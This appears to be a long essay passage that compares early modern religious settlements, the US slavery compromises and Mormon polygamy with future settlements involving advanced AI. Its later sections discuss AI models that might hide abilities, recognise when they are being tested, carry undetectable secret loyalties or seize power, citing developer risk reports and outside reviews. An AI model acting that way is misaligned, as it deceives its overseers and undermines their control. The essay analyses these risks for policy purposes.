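The oldest explanation for toleration is that everyone was too tired to keep fighting. Koyama associates it with the historian Herbert Butterfield, and notes that many scholars now reject it because religious conflict continued into the eighteenth century. Exhaustion probably helps explain why enemies sign a settlement, but it is a much weaker explanation of why their grandchildren keep it, since hardly anyone alive in 1740 could remember the Thirty Years' War.

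Weakening religious belief may have helped sustain the Westphalian settlement in its last decades, but it came too late to explain the first seventy years, when Protestant princes were still closing Catholic churches in reprisal. Peace may also have caused belief to weaken.

The best comparison is between Augsburg and Westphalia, because the country and the main confessions were the same. The second treaty had better rules and lasted much longer. But the princes of 1648 had also just lived through a catastrophic war, had foreign guarantors, and had learned that neither side could win. Any of these differences could have produced the longer peace, and two cases are not enough to determine which did.

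More cases of this sort would help only a little. If exhaustion, good institutions, an outside threat and weak belief can each be present or absent, there are sixteen possible combinations, and the table has only five settlements. The settlements also influenced one another, since the negotiators of 1648 worked from the text of 1555.

The order of events within a single settlement is somewhat better evidence. In Germany, Protestants stopped trusting the courts before they formed armed alliances, and in France the crown abolished the mixed courts before it revoked the edict. This makes it plausible that losing trusted courts helped break both settlements. But rulers who already meant to break a settlement may have started with the courts, as almost certainly happened in France.

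## When was leaving others alone the wrong answer?

American slavery is the clearest case. For forty years before the Civil War, politicians tried to keep the peace by dividing the country's land between slavery and free labour, and most of them promised to leave the other side's states alone. Their bargain was much like the Peace of Augsburg, except that the people who suffered most had no part in it. A Lutheran with a Catholic prince could at least sell his house and leave, while Virginia law still treated an enslaved woman who left the state as her owner's property.

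The bargaining model that compares dividing with fighting includes gains and losses only for sides that can fight or sign a settlement. A split that suits both sides can still be terrible for people who can do neither.

### A line that owners could reach across

In 1819 the Union had eleven slave states and eleven free ones, and Missouri wanted to join as a slave state. Congress agreed the next year, but admitted Maine as a free state to keep the balance. It also banned slavery north of latitude 36°30′ in the rest of the Louisiana Purchase, the land the United States had bought from France. Under the text in the National Archives' *Missouri Compromise (1820)*, the ban was to last "forever", but Congress repealed it in 1854.

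The section of the Missouri Compromise that barred slavery north of the 36°30′ line also let owners recover anyone who escaped across it. Milestone Documents' *Missouri Compromise* describes this clause as particularly important to the proslavery side. A Lutheran duke needed Bavaria only to leave him in peace, but a slaveholder in Kentucky needed Ohio to send people back, because otherwise anyone who got across the river would be free. Northerners could not leave slavery alone, because the bargain required them to help enforce it.

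Many Northerners refused to help slaveholders recover people they claimed as fugitives, and Northern states passed laws to protect those people. Congress responded with the Fugitive Slave Act of 1850. Under the act, federal commissioners decided without a jury whether someone was the runaway an owner described, and the accused person could not testify. A commissioner earned $10 for sending someone south and $5 for letting them go, a difference supporters attributed to the extra paperwork. Marshals could order bystanders to help, and anyone who obstructed them risked a $1,000 fine and six months in prison.

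Slaveholders reported 1,011 escapes in a year to the 1850 census, about one for every 3,200 enslaved people. The true figure was probably higher, but escape could never have emptied the plantations. The Fugitive Slave Act did more to change opinion in the North. In 1854, troops marched the runaway Anthony Burns past huge crowds in Boston to a ship bound for Virginia. People who had been willing to let Virginia manage its own affairs found that harder when they saw the law enforced in their own streets.

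### New land and a new ruling

The Missouri Compromise line of 1820 divided slave from free territory only in land that the United States already held. The country went on taking territory from Mexico and from Native nations, and each new state would add two senators. Neither side could feel safe while the other might gain enough states to outvote it in the Senate. The princes at Westphalia could fix the religious status of parishes as it stood in 1624 because the Empire was not about to add many new principalities.

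Senator Stephen Douglas of Illinois wanted to get the question of slavery in the territories out of Congress. His Kansas-Nebraska Act of 1854 repealed the old ban on slavery in Kansas and Nebraska and let the settlers of each territory decide for themselves, which he called "popular sovereignty". The result then depended on who turned up to vote. Just before Kansas elected its first legislature in March 1855, officials counted 2,905 eligible voters, but 6,307 people voted. Thousands had come from Missouri just for the election. Kansas soon had two rival governments fighting a small civil war.

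The Supreme Court went further in 1857. Dred Scott, an enslaved man, sued for his freedom because his owner, an army surgeon, had taken him to live in Illinois and then at a fort north of the 1820 line. Chief Justice Roger Taney ruled that Black Americans could not be citizens, and that Congress had never had the power to ban slavery in the territories because the Constitution protected slaves as property. The ruling opened every territory to slavery, 37 years after the compromise had closed most of a huge region to it. Congress could not draw another line even if both sides wanted one.

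### What peace would have cost the enslaved

The number of enslaved people in the United States rose from about 1.5 million in 1820 to almost 4 million in 1860. In the decades before the Civil War, traders and migrating owners moved roughly a million people from the older slave states to the cotton lands further south and west, often splitting up families. Much of this happened while most white politicians thought the compromises over slavery were working.

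After Abraham Lincoln won the presidency in 1860, Senator John Crittenden of Kentucky proposed extending the 1820 line to California, with a clause to stop any later amendment from undoing the deal. Congress rejected his plan, but in March 1861 it sent the states an amendment that would have barred Congress forever from abolishing slavery where it existed. Lincoln said he had no objection. This attempt at lock-in failed mainly because the seceded states no longer wanted to bargain.

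Suppose they had accepted, and slavery had lasted until 1888, when Brazil became the last country in the Americas to abolish it. If the enslaved population had kept growing as it did in the 1850s, it would have reached about 7 million by then, most of them born after the deal.

The American Civil War killed between 620,000 and 750,000 soldiers, and a person could reasonably have hoped for another way to end slavery. Lincoln tried to find one by offering federal money for gradual emancipation to the slave states that stayed in the Union, but even Delaware, which had fewer than 1,800 enslaved people, refused. The South had seceded because the Republicans wanted to stop slavery from spreading, though they had not proposed a war to free anyone. So there were options in 1860 besides toleration and invasion, but it is hard to say whether any peaceful policy would have ended slavery within a generation.

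### Letting the states decide

The American law professor Roderick Hills (2006), in *Federalism as Westphalian Liberalism*, defends a strategy much like Douglas's for other disputes. He describes three ways to handle a bitter disagreement without ruling on who is right. A country can leave the matter to individuals, as John Stuart Mill wanted; to a national legislature so varied that no faction easily dominates, as James Madison wanted; or to states or provinces, which Hills calls "Westphalian" liberalism. The name would suit Augsburg better, because the 1648 Peace of Westphalia took away much of a local ruler's power over his subjects' churches.

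In *Federalism, Democracy, and Deep Disagreement*, Hills (2018) discusses cases where protecting one side's idea of a basic right violates the other's. For example, an employer thinks it a sin to pay for contraception, and an employee thinks she has a right to insurance that covers it. A national rule, even a moderate one, leaves somebody in every state feeling wronged. If each state chooses its own rule, both views prevail somewhere.

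Hills would limit how much states can choose. He imagines four states, from the most secular, A, to the most religious, D. People in A would like to make their own rules, but they also care how D treats its citizens, even if they never go there. Hills calls this a moral "externality", or spillover, and cites Lincoln on slavery as an example. If D could do anything it liked, people in A might give up their own freedom to get a national law that restrained D. Hills would therefore let states choose only among "reasonable" rules, meaning those that can be defended persuasively from the country's shared history.

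That test would have been of little use in 1850. The Constitution required the return of fugitive slaves, and most of the early presidents had owned slaves, so Southerners could defend slavery by appealing to the country's history. Hills is writing about religious exemptions and clearly does not mean to include slavery, but the reason for excluding it has to come from outside the test. Oxford Political Review's *Union Without Uniformity* (2026), which also defends leaving moral disputes to the states, bases the exclusion on the principle of human equality and argues that tolerating slavery anywhere destroyed the point of the Union.

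Hills also relies on citizens having an equal say in what their rights are, but enslaved people had no vote, and the Constitution gave their owners' states extra seats in Congress by counting three fifths of them. He says an advantage of his approach is that people would argue about which government should decide instead of about the decision itself, but in Kansas people killed each other over who should decide.

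Even where nobody is enslaved, local laws usually affect people elsewhere. Gerken and Dawson, in *Living Under Someone Else's Law*, point out that guns sold under lax rules in Virginia and Georgia end up in New York. They think such friction can be healthy because it forces people to argue about things they would rather ignore, and they say it was once "too easy" for national politicians to leave racial equality to the segregated South. The Burns case fits their argument because it forced Bostonians to confront slavery, but it did so by sending Burns back into slavery.

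### The wives of Utah

In 1856 the Republican platform condemned slavery and polygamy as "twin relics of barbarism". The Mormons, members of the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints, had moved to Utah after mobs drove them out of Missouri and Illinois. Although they lived about as far from other Americans as they could get, Congress banned polygamy in the territories in 1862. Officials barely enforced the ban for years.

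George Reynolds, a secretary to the Mormon leader Brigham Young, became the test case. He showed that his church expected men to take more than one wife if they could, and taught that those who refused would be damned. The Supreme Court upheld his conviction for bigamy in 1879. In *Reynolds v. United States*, Chief Justice Morrison Waite held that Congress could not punish opinions but could punish actions, whatever the believer's reasons. He asked whether a government would have to permit human sacrifice if someone thought it a necessary part of worship.

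Comparing polygamy to human sacrifice assumes the point in dispute. A sacrificed man is dead and had no choice, whereas many plural wives said they had chosen their marriages and were glad of them. In January 1870 several thousand women met in Salt Lake City to defend polygamy. A few weeks later the territory gave women the vote. Some outsiders had expected women voters to end polygamy, but they didn't, and in 1887 Congress took away their vote.

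Other women opposed plural marriage. Ann Eliza Young left Brigham Young and toured the country lecturing against it. Congress paid for a refuge in Salt Lake City for women who wanted to leave, but very few came. Perhaps most wives were content, or perhaps they could not face losing their children, neighbours and hope of heaven. The court record says that Reynolds's second wife, Amelia Jane Schofield, "had no home, except with the accused", which could describe a wife or a captive. Officers could not find her for his trial, so the court used her testimony from an earlier one.

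The campaign against Mormon polygamy punished church membership as well as the practice itself. More than a thousand men went to prison in the 1880s, and some wives did too, for refusing to testify. In *Davis v. Beason*, in February 1890, the U.S. Supreme Court let Idaho deny the vote to anyone who belonged to a church that taught polygamy, even a man with one wife. Congress had also dissolved the church as a corporation and begun seizing its property. That September the church's president, Wilford Woodruff, declared that he would obey the marriage laws and advised members to do the same. Forethought uses this as an example of outside pressure changing what people believe, since most Mormons now disapprove of polygamy.

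Small breakaway Mormon groups still practise polygamy. In 2011 a Texas jury convicted the leader of one, Warren Jeffs, of sexually assaulting two girls, aged 12 and 15, whom he had taken as wives. In 2020 Utah reduced the penalty for polygamy between willing adults to roughly that of a traffic offence, but kept heavy penalties for those who used force or fraud. Supporters hoped that victims would be more willing to go to the police if doing so did not expose their whole family to prison. This seems a better policy than the federal policy of 1887, because it left most of the marriages alone and concentrated on protecting the people in them who had not agreed.

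### Is the freedom to leave enough?

The political theorist Chandran Kukathas thinks that a community may run itself as it likes if its members are free to leave. In *The Liberal Archipelago* (2003) he describes a good society as a collection of separate associations, with no authority entitled to make them all liberal. He accepts that some would deny their children schooling or medical care. He does not approve of this, but he thinks a government with the power to correct every community will often be wrong, and that its mistakes will affect everyone. He has a point, since the United States, Canada and Australia all took Indigenous children from their families, and many of the officials responsible thought they were rescuing them.

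Susan Moller Okin, a feminist political philosopher, replied that the people who most need to leave a community are usually the least able to. In a 2002 essay on women's right of exit, she argued that girls in many strict communities get less schooling than their brothers, marry young, and learn early that disobedience disgraces the family. A woman of thirty with four children and no trade may have the right to leave but no practical way to use it. Okin also thought it unfair to offer her only that right, since she may love her faith and want to be treated better within it.

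Brian Barry took a position between these in *Culture and Equality* (2001). He would let adults join communities as strict as they pleased, so long as they could leave without losing too much, but he wanted the state to make sure children learned enough to live outside. He therefore objected to *Wisconsin v. Yoder*, the 1972 case in which the Supreme Court let Amish parents take their children out of school at about fourteen. Kukathas could answer that some young Amish leave all the same, but we learn little from them about those who stayed because farming was the only work they knew.

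Scott Alexander, who later wrote some of *AI 2040*, tried to combine freedom for communities with protection for children in *Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism* (Slate Star Codex, 2014). In the post's thought experiment, a wizard discovers empty islands and gives a ship to any group that wants to found its own society. One island might ban sexual deviancy and another slurs. A central government, UniGov, stops the islands from invading or polluting each other. It also stops them from broadcasting at each other, so a community that hates television never has to see any.

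Alexander says UniGov's most important task is to "think of the children". His example is a conservative Christian island where a couple's daughter turns out to be an atheist and a lesbian. She can walk into a UniGov embassy and get a free flight to another island, and if anyone tries to stop her, UniGov destroys the city. Alexander sees that a young or frightened child might never ask, so UniGov also enforces strict laws on child-rearing and has its own teacher give every child a class about the other islands and how to reach them.

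This government is much larger than it first appears, because it puts a teacher on every island and backs each one with an army. The class also breaks the rule against unwanted broadcasts. Alexander calls his capital "inoffensive" and "neutral", but parents who think that unbelief leads to hell would see the teacher as a missionary sent to damn their children. If he is right that children need this protection, some communities will never regard the archipelago as leaving them alone.

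Alexander also doubts that adults would move much. Americans can already choose among fifty states, but hardly any move for political reasons, because they have jobs, friends and family where they are. Somin (2014), in *Foot Voting, Federalism, And Political Freedom*, is more hopeful. He grants that moving costs and local oppression of minorities can keep people from choosing a government by moving, but thinks critics exaggerate both problems. The segregated South offers evidence for both views. About six million Black Americans left it between 1910 and 1970, but those who stayed still needed federal law to get the vote.

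### Who is hurt, and could they refuse?

People say that a practice is intolerable for at least three different reasons, and a settlement can treat each of them differently.

| Complaint | Example | What a settlement can do |
|---|---|---|
| It offends outsiders | A Boston Protestant hates knowing that Mormons baptise people into a false church | Leave it alone |
| It harms members who agree to it | A grown woman becomes a third wife, knows other ways to live, and could divorce | Leave it alone, but keep the way out open and affordable |
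| It harms people who cannot agree or cannot leave | An owner sells a child away from her mother | Ban it in every share, and let someone check |

One community can give rise to all three complaints at once, so it is a mistake to ask whether to tolerate the Mormons or the South as a whole. Only the third complaint justifies imposing a floor rule without the consent of the community that has to obey it. Even then, outsiders have to ask whether enforcing the rule would hurt the victims more than it helped them.

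But each side will classify a practice to suit itself. Early modern persecutors would have put heresy in the bottom row, since they thought it damned children who had never chosen it. Slaveholders denied that there was a victim at all, or said that slavery was good for the enslaved. Abortion is still harder. One side sees a victim who cannot consent, while the other sees a woman forced to carry a pregnancy, and *Union Without Uniformity* notes that a court cannot stay neutral because any ruling implies an answer about when a human being acquires a right to life.

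One check that helps with some of these disputes is Bayle's demand that rulers justify force by principles the other side also accepts. This allows force against murder but not against heresy. Opponents of slavery could meet the demand because slaveholders knew it was bad to be whipped or sold. As Lincoln remarked, nobody who praised slavery ever asked to become a slave.

The other check is how hard a community works to keep people in. Slave states ran night patrols, and most restricted teaching enslaved people to read, precautions that make little sense for a contented population. By this measure, Utah in 1870, where wives could vote and get a divorce fairly easily, looks much better than slaveholding Virginia, though not necessarily good. But the check works only if victims would run or complain if they could, so it fails for infants, farm animals, and the digital minds that Forethought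 imagines, whose makers could design them never to complain.

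## Which lessons carry over to settlements made with advanced AI?

The religious settlements depended on armies, courts and changes of belief from one generation to the next, and advanced AI could affect all of these. It might provide a guarantor that never dies or loses a battle. It might also let one side win so easily that it has no reason to settle, and let parents permanently determine their descendants' faith. Nobody has made a settlement with advanced AI, so any comparison has to combine the old cases with forecasts and evidence about today's AI systems.

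### Could an AI guarantee the peace?

Charles XII of Sweden could protect the Silesian Lutherans only while he had an army. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, Moorhouse and MacAskill expect superintelligence to allow "iron-clad contracts", which no king could offer. MacAskill also writes in *How to make the future better* that advanced AI could make commitments binding indefinitely.

The parties could build an AI together, inspect it, and give it control of both sides' weapons, with the treaty as its instructions. That might deal with the problem Walter found in civil wars, where the weaker side has to disarm before it knows whether the stronger side will keep its word. An AI could also keep a complete record of who held what on a given day, whereas the commissioners who applied the 1624 rule had to question villagers about events a generation earlier.

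All of this requires both sides to know what the AI would do once it had that power, which nobody can know at present. In August 2026 the AI company Anthropic assessed whether its own models might be misaligned, meaning that they pursue aims their makers did not intend. Its *Risk Report* (2026) calls it "very unlikely" that the models have severe and pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed. It also gives reasons for doubt. For example, the models may have more hidden abilities, or realise more often that they are being tested, than the company believes.

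Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, examined that argument for METR, a group that evaluates AI models. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophe was indeed low, but mainly because the models could not yet do enough damage. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training, and thought the evidence was far from enough to rule out misalignment with confidence.

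Being too weak to threaten anyone is a poor basis for choosing a guarantor, because a guarantor has to be strong enough to overrule every party.

Outsiders also see only what the developer lets them see. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed their review, though it removed nothing. Anthropic removed a lot from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examines how much AI is speeding up the company's research. METR could publish its main conclusions but not most of the evidence it had found most informative, because Anthropic did not want to help competitors. A government asked to trust a guarantor built by its rival would probably see less than METR did and have more reason to suspect a trick.

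One such trick is a secret loyalty. MacAskill cites an analysis by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, who warn that AI systems could have loyalties to particular people that nobody else can detect. German Protestants at least knew that the emperor appointed the judges of the Aulic Council. A hidden loyalty might not show until the first serious dispute, after the losing side had given up its weapons.

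MacAskill's suggestions for preventing coups include buying military AI from several suppliers and having several branches of government oversee it. A settlement between hostile views could borrow from the *itio in partes* by using two AI guarantors, one built by each side, and allowing force only if both agree. The guarantors would often deadlock, so the parties would also need a baseline like the one of 1624 to settle who keeps what in the meantime.

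Someone must also decide what the rules mean. One critic of the AI Futures Project's plan complains that it proposes no procedures for disputes between governments over what the plan prohibits. In the plan's example, set in 2031, a Chinese company makes progress on AI that keeps learning while it works. The technology would be very valuable, but the existing safety checks are designed for models that do not change after testing. The Peace of Augsburg of 1555 had a similar gap in its procedures for disputes, which helped to ruin it.

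An AI judge could help by ruling on thousands of hypothetical disputes before the parties signed anything. But this might also make it harder to reach an agreement. The negotiators at Augsburg could agree partly because they left some words vague, and parties who could see exactly which future disputes they would lose might never sign.

Until a trustworthy guarantor exists, people will have to rely on older methods such as deterrence. The AI Futures Project's plan uses "Mutually Assured Compute Destruction" to keep the United States and China to their agreement. This is a *modus vivendi*, and it works only while each side can destroy the other's computer chips.

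### What happens when one side can win cheaply?

Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that investors with superintelligent advice would disagree less often about the future. They are writing about trade, but generals with such advice should also disagree less about who would win a war. Advice alone would not stop a government from hiding its strength, so the sides would still need a way to inspect each other.

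In the bargaining model, even a small disagreement about the odds can rule out a deal between sides that condemn each other, so better forecasts should make a deal easier to reach. But a large lead for one side would leave little for the other. In the table, each side again loses 3 for every unit of resources under the other's practice, and B loses 0.2 from a fight itself.

| Situation | A's chance of winning | Cost of a fight to A | Smallest share A accepts | Largest share B concedes |
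|---|---|---|---|---|
| The sides are evenly matched | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| A has a large lead | 0.95 | 0.01 | 0.9475 | 1 |
| A is certain to win | 1 | 0.01 | 0.9975 | 1 |

Evenly matched sides can divide the resources about equally. But if one side is certain to win and would lose almost nothing by fighting, the other can hope for at most a quarter of one percent of them.

MacAskill thinks superintelligence could plausibly give whoever controls it a decisive advantage, if only because its labour would soon make up more than 99 percent of the economy. The last two rows of the table are therefore at least as important as the first.

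A quarter of one percent might still be enough for some views. If there were a billion galaxies to share, it would come to 2.5 million, and a community that wanted one galaxy would have little use for the rest. That share would not be enough for people who value every galaxy equally. No division would work if A objected to B's practice existing at all. If A's objection were a fixed loss of 0.5 instead of 3 per unit, the smallest share A would accept would be 1 + 0.5 − 0.01 = 1.49, which is more than everything.

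MacAskill argues that even a country in the lead should share, because 80 percent of a very large pie is much better than an 80 percent chance of the whole pie. That is true for a government that mainly wants its people safe and rich. But the two offers are equally good for a view that values every galaxy equally and considers a galaxy held by its rival three times as bad as one of its own is good. If the whole pie is worth 1 to that view, the certain share is worth 0.8 − (3 × 0.2) = 0.2, and the gamble averages (0.8 × 1) − (0.2 × 3) = 0.2. Only the losses from fighting give such a view a reason to prefer the deal.

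Even if A won and was generous, B would still have a problem, because it would keep its share only by A's permission. French Protestants were in this position after they lost their fortresses, when they kept their churches only by the king's permission.

The weaker side therefore has good reason to settle before anyone has a large lead. MacAskill notes that Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan are essential to the supply chain for advanced chips, which should give them considerable bargaining power early in a rapid acceleration of AI. That power may not last. French Protestants held the fortresses under temporary warrants, and probably should have pressed for something more permanent while the king still needed their cooperation. Countries in the chip supply chain could likewise try to trade their influence, while they have it, for rights that are harder to revoke.

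An early settlement might also be easier to reach. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that many people would be easy to satisfy in a bargain made today, but much harder to satisfy once they are immensely rich.

### "Keep me faithful"

In the two centuries after the Peace of Augsburg, many descendants of its signatories came to care less about the Mass, though no signatory had promised to. The change was slow and did not begin at once, but people died, their children saw things differently, and no government could fully prevent it.

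Wei Dai, a computer scientist who often writes about AI risk, doubts that this would happen again. In the discussion of the AI Futures Project's plan, he asked what would stop believers from telling their AIs to "keep me faithful to X", partly to show others how loyal they were. If the AIs did this well, the result could be *lock-in*, where values are fixed so firmly that later generations cannot change them.

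The participant who had defended "live and let live" was not very worried. The defender had already said it would be surprising if dogmatic settlers kept the same dogma for more than a few hundred or a few thousand years. In reply to Dai, the defender accepted that some people would try to lock in their faith, but thought this took an odd combination of religious orthodoxy and strategic thinking about advanced AI, so such people would control only a small part of the universe. The defender thought even they would probably find ways to create something beautiful over a billion years. The defender also suggested a global rule against permanent commitments by people who had no idea what they were giving up.

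Dai answered that no strategic thinking was necessary, because among billions of believers somebody would give the instruction as soon as an AI could follow it, and others would copy them. He compared it to older ways of enforcing faith, such as the threat of hell for unbelievers. UmamiCuboid went further, expecting lock-in to be normal among fundamentalists, whose communities often encourage them never to put themselves in a position to question their faith.

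Dai seems to be right that the instruction would be easy to give and would spread. Moorhouse and MacAskill offer some support when they compare future AI advisers to those politicians choose today, who mostly share their employer's outlook. They expect some people to want moral advice only if it cannot lead them away from their starting beliefs, which might be religious. The defender's estimate that only a small share of people would opt in is a guess, as is UmamiCuboid's opposite estimate.

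Preserving a creed is harder than it sounds, though. Lutherans and Calvinists both claimed to follow the Augsburg Confession, which existed in more than one version. An AI told to keep a family faithful to the Confession would have to choose a version and then decide what it required of people living in another galaxy. Disputes that churches have usually had over centuries might have to happen at the start, and each faction could then keep its own answer indefinitely.

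Rawls thought a grudging truce might become a real agreement as people came to value its rules for their own sake. People who had locked in their beliefs could not change in this way. They might still keep a treaty if they had also locked in a duty to keep it, but their settlement would have to work as a truce forever, which none of the religious settlements did.

Leaving beliefs free to change would not necessarily help either. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect people with AI advisers, and perhaps altered minds, to diverge much further in their moral views than people do now. They compare this to two people walking from the same starting point, who are still close together after ten metres but may be far apart after a hundred miles. Neighbours who at first only disapprove of each other could therefore come to be horrified by each other.

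Trying to prevent AI from locking in people's religions can revive the old quarrel over conversion. A commenter in the Effective Altruism Forum discussion *If you think the Simulation Hypothesis seems likely* feared that AIs would lock people into their current religion because those people seemed to value faith. The commenter tentatively suggested that AI teach people good reasoning, which would eventually lead them to give up false religions. Most believers would call that a missionary campaign, and they would have no more reason to accept it than a Catholic prince had to admit Lutheran preachers.

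The defender's rule about informed commitments is milder, and many religious communities could probably accept it for adults. It protects children much less, because parents would be instructing the AI about someone else. A settlement could let people bind themselves but not their children. Enforcing this would mean checking what every family had told its AI, and many parents would resent that far more than visits from a teacher.

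### Rules that expire

MacAskill proposes guarding against lock-in by making the first arrangements explicitly temporary. A new law or institution would lapse after, say, 20 years unless people voted to renew it. He quotes Thomas Jefferson, who wrote to James Madison that the earth belongs to the living and that every law naturally expires after 19 years.

His other example is Intelsat, the international project that built the first global network of communications satellites. Its members began under interim agreements. After five years they started negotiating permanent ones, which came into force four years later. MacAskill says the temporary start helped persuade countries other than the United States to join.

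The Peace of Augsburg was temporary in a different way, since it would end only if Christians reunited. The hope of reunion made it easier to sign, as the interim terms did for Intelsat, but nobody had to vote to renew it. Under Jefferson's rule it would have expired in 1574, when a Catholic abbot's campaign in Fulda was setting Catholics and Protestants against each other, and a vote to renew it might well have failed.

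What happens when a settlement expires therefore matters at least as much as the expiry date. If a law about the use of space lapses and nothing replaces it, whoever is strongest at that moment can take what they like. A safer version would let the parties renegotiate at fixed times but keep the old terms in force until they agreed on new ones. That gives up part of what MacAskill wants, since a party that likes the old terms could then block any change.

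AI also makes it harder to choose how long a law should last before it expires. For minds that think a thousand times faster than people, twenty years would feel like twenty thousand. A constitution that seemed short-lived to the people who wrote it could bind hundreds of generations of such minds. MacAskill suggests that a law could expire after a certain amount of computation instead of a number of years.

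Laws cannot make every decision temporary. Once a probe has left for another galaxy at close to the speed of light, nobody can catch up with it to call it back. Temporary rules would therefore have to come with a delay on settlement. MacAskill proposes that new laws allow travel beyond the solar system only with international agreement. He thinks a treaty could include this requirement now without much opposition, because few governments expect such travel soon.

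### Who would be left out?

The Peace of Augsburg left out the Reformed and the Anabaptists. The Reformed had powerful princes by 1648, so the Peace of Westphalia gave them equal rights that year. It excluded the Anabaptists again because they had no princes and were mostly unwilling to fight.

An AI system powerful enough to threaten people could bargain for rights much as the Reformed princes did. MacAskill suggests giving AIs a right to good treatment, and perhaps ownership of themselves and payment for their work, partly because this would reduce their incentive to seize power. But many other digital minds, meaning beings that run on computers and might have experiences, could have no power at all.

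A similar problem came up in the thread where UmamiCuboid criticised the share-out. Another commenter asked why the plan offered rewards to misaligned AIs that cooperated but none to aligned ones. A member of the project replied that they would want to reward aligned AIs too. If only dangerous AIs were rewarded, a settlement would repeat the mistake of 1648, and every later party would learn that being harmless brings no reward.

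Moorhouse and MacAskill think much past moral progress happened because mistreated groups protested and went on strike. Chickens cannot protest or strike, and people slaughter about 200 million of them a day. People could even design digital minds to enjoy their servitude, which might still be wrong.

Groups that cannot bargain can sometimes rely on others to bargain for them. If treating digital minds well is cheap, Moorhouse and MacAskill expect that the few people who care could pay everyone else to do it. Most of the history is less hopeful than this prediction. Prussia, for example, gave land to the Protestants of Salzburg but did not fight for their right to stay in Salzburg.

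People not yet born have even less influence. The settlement of 1648 fixed the public worship of villages for grandchildren who had no say in it, though they could at least object or convert once they grew up. A division of the universe could bind people for millions of years. It could also determine which people come to exist, and those who never exist cannot object. Moral views differ sharply on whether they lose anything, so a settlement cannot protect their interests without taking sides.

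Digital minds would also make it difficult to decide who gets a vote. A sect could copy its most devout member a million times before an election. If the copies can vote, the sect wins, and if they cannot, a million beings who may be people have no say. Giving each community equal votes, like the parity in the city of Augsburg, would make copying useless for winning power, but it would not settle how much the copies themselves deserve.

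### What would a ban on torture ban?

The floor rules in *AI 2040* ban slavery and torture, but both are hard to define for new kinds of mind, and existing law offers limited help. The 1984 United Nations convention defines torture as deliberately inflicting severe pain or suffering on a person, with some involvement by an official. The 1926 Slavery Convention defines slavery by the powers of ownership that someone exercises over a person. Both definitions rely on everyone being able to recognise a person, and usually also a person in pain.

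With digital minds, it isn't obvious which ones are suffering or which are enslaved. A programmer could build a system that screams but feels nothing, or one that suffers terribly and reports that all is well. A novelist's AI might simulate a prisoner in such detail that nobody could tell whether the prisoner was a fictional character or a real victim. Anyone who owns the computer a mind runs on can pause, edit or delete it, so almost every digital mind would be a slave from the start under the 1926 Slavery Convention's definition, though a mind built to love its work might refuse its freedom.

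Parties who sincerely agree that suffering is bad could still disagree about all of these cases. Moorhouse and MacAskill observe that even two people who both want to maximise happiness may disagree about what happiness is and which physical systems have it. They also think that much of today's moral agreement concerns things like health and wealth, which are useful for almost any goal, and that this agreement will break down when people can pursue their final goals directly. Bayle's demand that rulers justify force by shared principles would then allow fewer floor rules, because there would be fewer shared principles.

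One response is to let advanced AI decide. In the forum discussion, a member of the AI Futures Project wrote that AIs might be good enough at philosophy to solve nearly all such problems, and that using them for this was basically the right approach. The member conceded that making AIs that good may be very difficult and may not happen by default. Even a correct answer would have to persuade people who expected a different one, and a colony told that its favourite entertainment was torture would want to know who had trained the AI.

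The Peace of Augsburg (1555) "suspended" the bishops' courts without deciding whether Lutherans were heretics. A floor rule could be similarly modest, banning particular acts that an inspector can check while leaving open which minds are conscious. It could forbid building a mind that is unable to report distress, for example. That would give a miserable mind some chance of being heard, at little loss to a contented one. The rule would still miss cruelties that nobody foresaw, so someone would need the power to add to the list of banned acts. Deciding who gets that power could be as hard as defining torture. Americans, for example, fought over who should decide whether to allow slavery in Kansas.

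### Paying people to stop

A party can also create something its neighbour abhors so that the neighbour will pay it to stop. Moorhouse and MacAskill distinguish such threats from ordinary moral trade by their effect on the victim. When Annie agrees to stop littering if Bob starts recycling, both think the world has improved. When Alice threatens to mistreat animals unless Bob pays her, Bob would rather she had never existed, whether he pays or not.

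Threats could cause very large losses. Suppose that, on some moral view, using resources to cause suffering is 100 times as bad as using the same amount to create happiness is good. If people used 1 percent of all resources to carry out threats, the harm would be 1 × 100 = 100 units, more than the 99 units of good that the rest could produce. Threats can do damage even when nobody carries them out. Moorhouse and MacAskill note that people with the right moral views may be less willing to threaten others, and so could lose most of their resources to more ruthless people.

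Early modern Europe offers only partial parallels. When Prussia closed the Catholic church at Minden, it used Catholics' distress to put pressure on the elector Palatine, but only to make him undo a wrong. North African corsairs held Christians for ransom, and Catholic religious orders raised money to free them partly by warning that the captives might abandon their faith. But the corsairs would have taken captives anyway, since they could also sell them or put them to work.

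The siege of Jerusalem in 1187 is a closer parallel. Saladin was about to take the city and at first refused to offer terms. According to the chronicler Ibn al-Athir, the Christian commander, Balian of Ibelin, then threatened to kill his Muslim prisoners and destroy the Dome of the Rock and the al-Aqsa Mosque. Balian would have gained nothing from the destruction itself, but he threatened it because Saladin could not bear it. Saladin then agreed to let the inhabitants buy their freedom.

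Religious history contains true threats of this kind, but Balian could threaten only the prisoners and buildings he already held. Someone with enough computers could create new victims whenever they wanted more money. The other side would also have trouble telling a threat from a sincere practice. A colony that asks for three galaxies in exchange for giving up a cruel ritual may believe in the ritual, or may have invented it to get the galaxies.

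A baseline date might help, as the 1624 rule did with seized churches. A settlement could forbid payment for giving up any practice that began after the parties signed it. This would remove much of the profit from inventing abhorrent practices in order to be paid to stop, but it would be unfair to people who sincerely adopted a new practice later, as the 1624 rule was to the Protestants of Salzburg.

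A ban on threats would also need an enforcer, because Alice could ignore it and make her threat anyway. Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that every party would accept a legal system that reliably prevented threats, or that such a system would be stable. A party that cares about little except its own territory has the most to gain from threatening others and the least to fear from their threats, so the others would probably have to offer it something in return for agreeing to the ban.
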